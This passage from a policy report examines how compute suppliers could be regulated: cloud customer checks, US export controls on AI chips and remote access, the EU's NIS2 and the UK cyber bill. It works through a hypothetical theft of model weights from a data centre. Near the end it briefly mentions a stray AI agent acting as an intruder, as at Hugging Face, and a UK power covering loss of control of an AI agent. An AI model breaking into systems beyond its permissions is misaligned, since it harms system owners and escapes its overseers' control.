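Cost is a reasonable worry, given that American financial firms spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim reply that a compute scheme would involve only a handful of customers, each spending tens of millions of dollars, and that providers may already check such customers' ability to pay. This is a good reply as long as the threshold rises with the amount of computing used for training, which Egan and Heim estimated doubled every six to twelve months. At that rate,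 it would grow 8 to 64 times in three years, and a fixed threshold would gradually catch many ordinary companies. Heim and colleagues also worry that compliance costs could keep smaller providers out of the market.

### Customers who move abroad

A customer that disliked the checks could rent elsewhere. Egan and Heim thought American providers were strong enough for a purely American scheme to matter, but they expected it to push some customers abroad over time. Foreign governments may also distrust a system that sends information about their companies to the US government. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's own government, which would then share some information with the United States.

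Both papers propose modeling international cooperation on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering. Countries that refused to join could lose access to advanced American chips. The November rule already uses access to chips as leverage, though for a narrower purpose. The threat might make joining attractive, but it could also encourage countries to buy chips elsewhere or make their own. Heim and colleagues admit that nobody has measured how readily customers would move.

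### Developers that own the machines, and providers that own shares

KYC checks add very little when the customer and the provider are the same company, as when Google trains models on its own cloud. This is a large gap in any scheme that relies on cloud companies, because the regulator needs an independent check on what the company is training, and the company's own cloud division can't provide one. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to in-house computing anyway, but they recognise that a company's cloud and AI divisions could collude, and suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspection by the regulator. Egan and Heim add that the government would probably need new legal authority to cover in-house computing.

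A provider that has invested in its customer, as Amazon has in Anthropic and Microsoft has in OpenAI, gains if the developer moves fast, so it has a reason to overlook a missing report. Heim and colleagues recommend extra outside scrutiny, rules to keep providers independent enough of their customers, and perhaps limits on the closest partnerships.

A provider that competes with its customer may be tempted to be too strict. Google rents computing power to Anthropic, and a duty to monitor Anthropic's training could give Google a reason to look more closely at a rival's plans. Google could also report Anthropic as suspicious, or delay its order while making further checks. A fixed threshold leaves less room for this than a vague list of "high-risk" signs, because the provider only has to determine whether the customer has used 10²⁶ operations. The provider could also separate the staff who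 make the checks from those who build its own models, although a regulator would have to inspect the provider to confirm that it had.

### Training that needs less computing

All of these proposals assume that dangerous models need an unusual amount of computing. Egan and Heim concede that this isn't always true, since some specialised models that could help design biochemical weapons need far less. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations over time. The government could lower the threshold in response, but then more customers would face the checks, and the scheme would lose some of its advantage on privacy and cost.

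For the largest developers, however, 10²⁶ operations is now a small amount of computing. All the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, could perform that many operations in less than two days if it worked on one training run at 40% utilisation. The government would learn almost nothing from a report that OpenAI had crossed the threshold, because it already knows that OpenAI trains frontier models. It would learn much more from a report about an unknown company, or from a record showing that a known developer had used far more computing power than it had reported.

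## Export controls on chips and on rented computing power

Congress has never required American cloud companies to report on their AI customers, but the companies that sell AI chips already answer to a regulator for some of their sales. BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decides whether Nvidia or AMD may ship an advanced chip to a Chinese buyer. It can ask who will use the chip, attach conditions, or refuse. Since November 2026, many foreign data centres that rent out these chips have needed its permission too.

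The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the Act lets the president regulate exports, mainly through the Commerce Department, to protect national security and support foreign-policy and economic objectives. The Act was not written to address the safety of AI models, which limits how BIS can use it inside the United States.

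### Which chips need a licence

Advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090 of BIS's control list. The entry relies mainly on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about

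1,000 × 16 = 16,000.

The H200 is far above the main threshold of 4,800, which BIS set in October 2023. The controls also cover some weaker chips if they pack enough processing into a small area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many of them.

Whether a sale needs a licence then depends on the destination and the buyer. An exporter needs one to ship a listed chip to China or any other member of Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains that an exporter also needs a licence to ship the chip anywhere outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries or in Macau. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary in Malaysia. Nvidia needs no licence to sell the same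 chip to an American developer in Texas.

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse to license H200 sales to China. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow them, and BIS then issued a rule replacing the presumption with case-by-case review. Case-by-case review applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful.

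An exporter that wants this review must meet several conditions, including independent laboratory testing of the chips and disclosure of information about the buyer's customer checks and remote users. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that the exporter must certify that US supply is sufficient and that the sale will not delay American orders. That last condition protects American customers from shortages and has little to do with how the Chinese buyer uses the chips. The government also planned to take a 25% fee.

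The penalties for breaking export controls are much heavier than those in the frontier AI laws. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. BIS can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction. If a company sold 20,000 chips without a licence at $30,000 each, the maximum civil penalty would be $1.2 billion, compared with $3 million for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois. BIS can also bar a company from exporting at all, which would probably worry a chip company more than a fine.

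### What happened to 879,868 chips

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter. Nvidia's H200 has about the same processing speed as its H100, and AMD's MI325X is somewhat faster. If all the approved chips had reached China, they would have provided at least half as much computing power as Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

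The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31% of the approved chips, and all are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks.

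The approvals did not necessarily break any rule, because the Pentagon's list does not by itself forbid chip sales to the companies on it. The Commerce Department says its January rule added significant national-security requirements. But the approvals show that a licence requirement can be strict as written and still allow many sales, depending on who decides.

Far fewer chips seem to have been delivered than the nearly 900,000 approved. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) cites a Reuters report from May that about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s but had received none. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. The large orders that Hindustan Times lists, including those for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, were still marked "not shipped". Nvidia said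 in November that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. Nobody has published a delivery total.

The records also raise doubts about how well BIS knows the buyers. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, as saying that two companies named in Nvidia's applications were "fake". He did not say that BIS had approved sales through them. If they were fake, the problem began with the most basic part of a customer check, confirming that the customer exists.

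### Why renting was not an export

A company that rents time on a chip in Malaysia sends its data and code to the data centre and gets results back, but never receives the chip. For years the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the view that the data centre was exporting nothing, because it was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

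BIS developed this view in three advisory opinions, described in Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). In 2009 it concluded that a cloud provider is not the exporter when a customer creates controlled technology on the provider's computers and then sends it abroad. In 2011 it concluded that the provider doesn't need licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data. In 2014 it concluded that letting people use software online is not an export as long as they don't download it.

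It made sense not to treat remote use of ordinary software as an export, since a company selling online accounting tools would otherwise have had to ask whether every foreign login was one. But an AI chip is valuable for the computations it performs, which a customer can get without owning the chip. In October 2023 BIS required a licence to ship advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, without stating whether renting counted. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly to serve customers in China.

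*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. According to the brief, that would increase China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60%, which implies that it otherwise had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. The approved H200s and MI325Xs would have added about 80% or more to that base if all of them had arrived. These figures are rough, but they suggest that controls on direct sales would miss much of the computing power China can get.

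Customers can also rent better chips than they could buy. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra B300 chips recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. These chips are too powerful to qualify for the case-by-case review that BIS gives the H200.

### BIS changes its approach

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, restricts what foreign data centres may do with American chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will give companies headquartered in China, another country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5) or Macau more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing power. That threshold is equivalent to 750 H100s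 or H200s, at 16,000 TPP each.

The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting more than this amount to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips have not moved. The operator then needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

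These companies can't avoid the rule by paying someone else to do the training. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers using remote computing to train or supply models that go to them. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, because BIS considers them less dangerous.

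BIS has placed an additional control on exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted from them. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any buyer there unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Even then, the supplier must send BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight says the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies.

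The November rule sets a much lower limit on the computing power that data centres can rent to Chinese companies without a licence. According to WilmerHale, BIS says an older requirement already applied when a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. Early in November, Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. A data centre with 100,000 H100s might have met that standard while renting 49,000 to a Chinese laboratory, but the November rule requires a licence for more than 750.

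The National Law Review reads BIS as claiming that all such rentals to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023. WilmerHale's reading is narrower and fits the 50% standard better. The difference matters to data centres that rented out a smaller share of their chips before November, because BIS is telling companies to report themselves if they broke the older requirement.

It is also unclear whether BIS had the authority to issue the whole rule. It had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation, and the bill has not passed. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", and it has long restricted what foreign buyers may do with certain American products. The argument is reasonable for new shipments, where the exporter can decline to sell. It looks weaker for chips that a foreign data centre bought lawfully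 years ago, where the only new event is a rental contract.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the bill that BIS wanted, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, would add remote access to the activities that the Bureau of Industry and Security can control. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US export jurisdiction, over a network connection, from a different location than the item's. The access counts only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The bill doesn't specify whether the Secretary must make this finding for each customer or could make a single finding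 for all advanced chips.

The definition includes negligent as well as deliberate access, so BIS might be able to impose civil penalties on a provider that carelessly failed to check a customer. The bill leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged. It would not ban any rentals by itself, because BIS would still have to write rules on which items and customers needed a licence. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about those rules but would not need their approval.

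Suppose the foreign customer that ordered 20,000 chips from Fellside Compute belongs to a Chinese company. If the chips were in a Malaysian data centre, they would provide about 320 million TPP, more than 25 times the limit in the November rule, so Fellside would need a licence. If they were in Ohio, the rule would apparently not apply, because Fellside would not be exporting them or changing their use abroad. The House bill would let BIS require a licence in both cases.

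The Senate version, S. 3519, is narrower. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced it in December 2025.

| | November 2026 rule | House bill, H.R. 2683 | Senate bill, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Advanced AI chips, servers containing them, and related software and technology | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the control list |
| Customers | Companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there | Any foreign person | The governments, companies and people of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
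| Services | Remote computing above 12 million TPP | Any access through a network | Rented computing infrastructure |
| Chips in the United States | Apparently not covered | Covered | Apparently covered |

During the House debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner said the bill defined remote access as access by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That is the Senate version's definition. The House text he was supporting refers to any "foreign person", so it could apply to a customer in France if the Secretary found a serious risk.

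IAPS thinks the Senate bill defines cloud services too narrowly. The bill covers infrastructure as a service, in which a Chinese laboratory could rent bare machines from Fellside and install its own training software. It doesn't cover platform as a service, in which the laboratory could upload its data to a managed service and let Fellside's software run the training on the same chips. IAPS recommends adding managed services that let customers train or run AI models, while keeping the bill limited to products on the control list.

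This is a good criticism, because the difference matters to the engineers but hardly changes what the customer gets. A provider could turn one service into the other by adding software. The November rule avoids the problem by counting the computing power the customer can use.

IAPS is more cautious about a third kind of service, in which the customer uses finished software online. The House bill appears to cover this too, so it could let BIS control who uses an American AI model even if the model never leaves the developer's servers. IAPS warns that such a broad power could apply to a lot of ordinary software. It also points out that in its June letter to Anthropic, the government already tried to restrict foreign access to models under rules that did not clearly cover online use. If officials are going to do this anyway, it would be better for Congress to specify when they may.

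### What Congress may still pass

In March the Senate bill was pending in the Banking Committee, and neither version had become law by mid-November. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bills not enacted by then will expire. Supporters would then have to reintroduce the legislation in a Congress that Democrats control.

Two other bills concern sales of the chips themselves. One is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). As introduced, it would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip sales to China, and Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution. The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers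 to stop a sale he wanted. The notice might matter more than the power to block licences, because lawmakers learned the details of the H200 approvals only months after BIS granted them.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would help BIS find out where chips go after a sale. In its original form, it would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported. It would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. Chip suppliers would therefore have a direct duty to report problems that their customers might want to hide. The Act does not appear to have become law.

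The best chance for chip legislation this year may be the annual defence authorisation act for 2027. According to Kasanmascheff, as of 23 November a proposed Senate amendment would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips to countries including China, while the version the House had passed had no comparable provision. RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) reports instead that the Senate's defence bill already included the AI OVERWATCH Act. Kasanmascheff's account is more specific about the text's status, so it seems safer to treat the provisions as proposed. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) says the defence act's future is uncertain, with the two chambers still to negotiate a final version.

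### Megaspeed and Nvidia's role

Strict rules also depend on someone investigating suspicious sales. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US authorities began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion of smuggling some of them to China, which it denies. The case drew much more attention in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after revelations about his relationship with the woman who led Megaspeed. Commerce released its remote-access rule within days, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November.

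On 2 December four lawmakers questioned Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, in private. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of what he said. Kessler had given Teter permission to speak to the Commerce officials investigating Megaspeed. The officials told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open investigation. The summary doesn't show that the conversation changed the investigation, but a company with a commercial interest in a case would not normally get this kind of access.

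Teter also said that Nvidia decided in October 2025 to stop selling to Megaspeed. However, he may not have told Nvidia's customers in Southeast Asia, so some of them may have kept selling equipment with Nvidia chips to Megaspeed. Even if a chip company refuses to sell to a suspicious buyer, its chips can still reach that buyer through other companies that resell them.

The committee's account of how the government set conditions for the H200 sales is more troubling. Early in 2026 the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia, which asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for comments. The Chinese companies suggested edits. At Kessler's request, Teter joined a call with US agencies to explain their position. It is not clear whether the Commerce Department accepted any of the changes. The department, Nvidia and the four Chinese companies did not immediately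 respond to Reuters.

Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, and a chip seller may well know which conditions are impractical. But here the conditions were supposed to limit what the Chinese buyers could do with the chips, and Nvidia had an interest in making the terms acceptable to its customers. An agency with enough technical staff could have asked for the same information and checked it independently.

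### How far this authority reaches at home

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has much of what a regulator of AI suppliers would want. A few companies design most advanced AI chips, so BIS can follow a large part of the market through their licence applications. It can also set conditions before a sale and impose substantial penalties. But these powers apply only to exports and similar transactions involving a foreign person. An American developer that has done no safety testing can buy 100,000 chips from Nvidia without a BIS licence.

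The law's purpose also limits it. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military* quotes the Act's policy of restricting exports that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country". The November rule mentions weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which are also discussed in frontier AI safety, but whether it applies depends mostly on who the customer is. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s to train a harmless translation model could trigger the rule, but it would not cover an American company training a model that could help design a biological weapon.

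BIS could still help with safety in some cases. When an American developer wants to use chips in the United Arab Emirates, for instance, BIS might be able to make good data-centre security a condition of the export licence, since a theft there could also harm national security. The monthly reports on chips going to American companies in Malaysia and four other countries could help officials estimate how much computing power developers have abroad. The reports would not show what the developers were training, and another agency might have trouble getting them because export law generally keeps licensing information confidential.

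To oversee suppliers inside the United States, BIS would need a new law that gave it a different purpose and more power. If intruders broke into Fellside's data centre in Ohio and copied an unreleased model, BIS would have no general authority to inspect the building or order Fellside to fix its security.

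## Cybersecurity law for data centres and cloud providers in the EU and the UK

The EU's main cybersecurity law, a 2022 directive known as NIS2, regulates cloud companies and data centres directly, whoever their customers are. If Fellside's data centre were in Frankfurt instead of Ohio, officials could inspect it without waiting for a break-in. The UK has a similar bill in its last stages. NIS2 gives regulators authority over the companies that house and run AI models, and the UK bill would too, though neither began as an AI measure.

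### What NIS2 requires

NIS2 (*Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, EUR-Lex, 2022) covers cloud providers, data-centre operators and managed service providers, which run other companies' IT systems. A company is generally large enough to be covered if it has at least 50 staff, or if its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. It usually becomes an "essential entity", subject to stricter supervision, if it has at least 250 staff, or if its turnover exceeds €50 million and its balance sheet exceeds €43 million. The financial test matters for compute providers, which can be large businesses with few employees. Fellside might have only 100 staff, but 20,000 advanced chips at $30,000 each would cost $600 million.

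The law again leaves a gap for in-house computing. *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* covers data centres separately from cloud services, but its recitals exclude data centres that a company runs only for its own purposes. A developer that built such a site would not count as a data-centre provider, although another part of its business might bring it under the directive. For example, a developer that sells access to its models online may count as a cloud provider, since cloud computing can include software delivered as a service.

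Companies must manage the risks to their systems, which includes handling incidents, keeping backups and controlling access. Senior managers must approve and oversee these measures. Companies must also consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier. The rules reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV* also require them to take account of any EU-level assessments of critical supply chains. Fellside would therefore have to check the firm that supplies its remote-management software, much as a developer is supposed to check Fellside.

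The authorities can inspect an essential entity at random, order security audits, scan its systems and demand evidence. They can then give binding instructions, so German officials could make Fellside repair its management network before anyone broke in. They don't have to designate it first, because its size and line of business already bring it under the law. For smaller "important entities", the authorities generally act only after some indication that they have broken the law.

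Member states must set the maximum fine for essential entities at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and for important entities at no less than €7 million or 1.4%. The directive works through national laws, but some are late. ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026) reports that the French National Assembly passed its version on 17 November 2026, by 464 votes to 64. A joint committee of both chambers still had to consider the text.

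### The UK Bill

The UK has regulated cloud providers under rules from 2018, but those rules don't cover data centres as such. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would add them. The government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025, and the Commons debated its remaining stages on 16 June 2026, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Lords then added provisions on AI agents. MPs debated the Bill again in November, as Miller reports in *Cyber security*, but it does not appear to have become law by early December. Even once it is law, many duties won't apply until further regulations are made. The government plans to consult on these regulations and phase them in, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

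The Bill would cover data centres based on the electrical power available to their IT equipment. The threshold is 1 megawatt for most data centres and 10 megawatts for those that serve only their owner, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 works out at about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At that rate, 1 megawatt would run roughly 900 of these chips and 10 megawatts roughly 9,000. A site that could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would need about 38,000, far above both thresholds. Unlike NIS2, the Bill would therefore cover a frontier-scale data centre that a developer built in the UK solely for its own use.

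The UK may not have many large AI data centres for some time. Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), in *Data centres*, put the capacity of all UK data centres at about 2 gigawatts, barely more than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. The Bill is therefore likely to matter more for models that companies run in Britain for users than for models they train there.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise data centres day to day. The Information Commission, which is replacing the data protection regulator, would oversee cloud companies and medium-sized or large managed service providers. Both would have to register, manage the risks to their systems, and report serious incidents. A firm that remotely administers a developer's computers could count as a managed service provider. An evaluator such as Irregular probably would not if it only ran tests in its own environment,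 because the definition depends on access to the customer's systems.

*Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (Westminster Brief, 2026) sets out an amendment, proposed at the Commons committee stage, that would have limited how many customers in one sector a managed service provider could serve. The limit would have directly addressed concentration risk, but it would be hard to apply to frontier computing, where there are few developers and few providers large enough to serve them.

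The Bill as introduced sets maximum fines of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for more serious breaches, and £10 million or 2% for others, whichever is higher in each case. It would also let ministers give directions when a cyber threat endangers national security, and a company that disobeyed could be fined up to 10% of turnover.

### Could the UK designate an AI developer's supplier?

Regulators could designate a supplier as "critical" if the Bill does not already cover it. The supplier must provide goods or services directly to a regulated company, and depend on computer systems to do so. The regulator must also believe that an incident in those systems could disrupt an essential or digital service badly enough to affect the economy or daily life. The government's examples, given in Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, include suppliers of chemicals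 to water companies.

A firm that supplies only an AI developer could not usually be designated, because training a frontier model doesn't make the developer a regulated company. Fellside would not need to be designated, since the Bill would cover it anyway. The power is most useful for regulating companies that supply operators like Fellside. If Fellside and several other operators relied on one company to control their cooling remotely, Ofcom might designate that company, because an attack on it could shut them all down.

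The case for designating other AI suppliers is weaker. Nvidia sells chips to data centres, but a break-in at Nvidia would not normally stop chips it had already delivered from working, unless the attackers tampered with its software updates. Mercor is an even less likely candidate. Google is a regulated cloud provider, but its cloud would keep running if Mercor lost all its files.

A regulator could also designate the right critical supplier before it can require much of it, because the government intends to set the duties later. One complaint in written evidence published by the UK Parliament is that these suppliers face designation "without corresponding baseline duties".

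An AI developer could itself be designated when it is the supplier. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that this could happen if an energy company or data centre used the developer's model. That seems possible if the model helped control a power station, but not if staff only used it to draft emails. Smith also includes developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, but this is harder to reconcile with the original text because such a developer may have no direct dealings with the energy company.

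The government has also proposed controlling suppliers through their customers. *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a potential ban on buying from risky vendors. According to Lord Holmes, quoted in Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, ministers could require companies to submit technology contracts for security clearance before signing. These measures could keep a dangerous supplier out of a data centre, but they would not make the supplier any safer for its other customers.

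### An intruder copies a model's weights

Suppose Fellside has its main EU office and a data centre in Frankfurt, where it runs an unreleased model for a developer. An intruder gets in through the management network and copies the model's weights without disrupting any service. Fellside's engineers find the evidence at 9 a.m. on Monday.

NIS2 requires cloud providers and data centres to report "significant" incidents, which a 2024 Commission regulation defines. One test is whether a suspected malicious act compromised the confidentiality of data connected with the service. The theft of a customer's model weights should meet this test, even if the service was never interrupted.

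Fellside would have until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to send the German authorities an early warning, stating whether it suspected an attack and whether other countries might be affected. By 9 a.m. on Thursday it would have to send a fuller notification with a first assessment of the damage and any technical traces of the intruder. Within a month of that notification, it would have to submit a final report on the cause and the repairs.

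Fellside's duty to tell the developer is weaker. NIS2 requires a company to inform its customers, where appropriate, of an incident that is likely to harm the service they receive, and silently copying a file may not harm it. The authorities can order Fellside to warn customers about a serious threat, and its contract would probably require it to tell them. But under the directive alone, the German authorities could know about the theft before the model's owner did.

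Once the developer knew of the breach, it might also have to report it under the AI Act. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act's rules for general-purpose AI have five days to tell the AI Office about a serious security breach, including the theft of weights.

If the data centre were near London and the UK Bill were in force, Fellside would notify Ofcom on a similar timetable and send a copy to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority. Comms Council UK (2026) notes that the Bill's definition of an incident includes events that could affect a company's systems, even if no data has been compromised. Only significant incidents must be reported, but the theft of a frontier model from inside the management network would very likely qualify.

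| | NIS2, Frankfurt | UK Bill as introduced, London |
|---|---|---|
| First report | German authorities, by Tuesday 9 a.m. | Ofcom, by Tuesday 9 a.m. |
| Fuller report | By Thursday 9 a.m. | By Thursday 9 a.m. |
| Final report | Within a month of the fuller report | No equivalent deadline |
| Telling the developer | If the theft is likely to harm its service, or the authorities order it | As soon as reasonably practicable after the fuller report, if the theft is likely to harm the developer |
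| Developer's own report | AI Office, within five days if it signed the code | No specific duty for frontier models |

Until the Bill takes effect, Fellside would probably have no duty under UK cybersecurity law to report this theft. The 2018 rules require a cloud provider to report an incident only if it substantially affects the service, and they don't cover the data centre.

These laws cover much of what the American ones leave out. In California, New York and Illinois, only the developer has to report a stolen model, and only if someone is killed or injured. Under NIS2, Fellside would break the law if it hid the theft to keep its customers, and an inspector could find the evidence in its logs. But the reporting deadlines start only when Fellside becomes aware of the incident. If its engineers never noticed the intruder, nobody would have to report anything, although the authorities could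 penalise Fellside for monitoring its systems badly.

### What cybersecurity law leaves out

NIS2 and the UK Bill protect the security and continuity of services. An Ofcom inspector could ask Fellside who can enter the building, whether the backup generators work and how it separates one customer's machines from another's. The inspector would have no reason to ask what data went into a model or how it performed in a test for biological weapons. Fellside could meet every requirement while a customer used its machines to train a dangerous model. Researchers have proposed that cloud providers carry out checks on frontier customers, but these laws do not require them to.

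The Lords' changes could give the UK some information about the models. In October the government tabled a new clause that, according to Smith, would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Miller, who runs technology at an AI security company, describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked a minister for an example of what this would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

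The two accounts may describe different parts or versions of the provisions. On Miller's reading, the power might help if the intruder at Fellside turned out to be a stray AI agent, as at Hugging Face, but it would not let anyone routinely examine models before something went wrong. If Smith is right, the UK could learn much more about testing, but it would do so by supervising the developer and would not need Fellside.

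The government has resisted going further. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. Ministers replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", Mondaq reports. Before the government tabled its clause, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had warned that incident reporting might bind only the victims that operate essential services, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. In the Irregular cases, such a rule would have relied on reports from companies that had not noticed the break-ins.

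### Too many regulators for one intrusion

Microsoft objects that the UK Bill could regulate the same operation twice. If Microsoft runs a data centre only to provide its cloud service, Ofcom could supervise the data centre while the Information Commission supervises the cloud service. According to Mondaq, Microsoft wants the Bill to exclude data centres that serve as infrastructure for other regulated digital services. Fellside would have the same problem after the London intrusion, when it might have to report the theft of one file to two regulators.

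Companies that operate across borders face more duties. *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* (Flack, 2026) describes security chiefs dealing with overlapping British and European rules. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers of connected products, including software, to report serious incidents. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that these reports are additional to existing ones, though standalone cloud services generally fall outside the Act. Data protection law requires another report if an intruder takes personal data, and a provider that serves banks may also answer to financial regulators.

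European governments have mostly responded by simplifying the paperwork. NIS2 generally puts a cloud or data-centre company under the authorities of the one EU country where it has its main establishment. The French bill would let companies report to the cybersecurity, data protection and financial authorities through a single channel, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a similar entry point for the whole EU. A shared form would save Fellside time during an emergency, but its lawyers would still have to work out which laws applied and whether the incident met each law's test.

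The UK government replies that the scope is already narrow. "We regulate only where we must," a minister told Parliament, according to Westminster Brief. The Bill requires regulators to coordinate before designating a critical supplier that several of them might want to supervise. But the government has rejected Lord Birt's proposal for a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which would have reduced the overlap further.

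Microsoft's complaint about duplicate reports is fair, but letting one report satisfy both regulators would fix the problem. The exclusion Microsoft proposes could also remove much of Ofcom's authority over the sites where a failure would do the most damage, because the largest cloud companies run many of the biggest data centres. The Information Commission, which usually deals with personal data, would then have to judge the power supplies and physical security of those sites.

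## American bank regulators' power to examine banks' suppliers

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal regulators examine work that a bank pays someone else to do. If Fellside Compute kept a bank's customer accounts in its Ohio data centre, bank examiners could inspect its security there, but no federal agency could routinely do so if it stored an unreleased AI model there instead. Regulators have used the Act for decades, so it should offer better evidence than the newer cyber laws on whether supervising suppliers prevents failures.

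### What the Act covers

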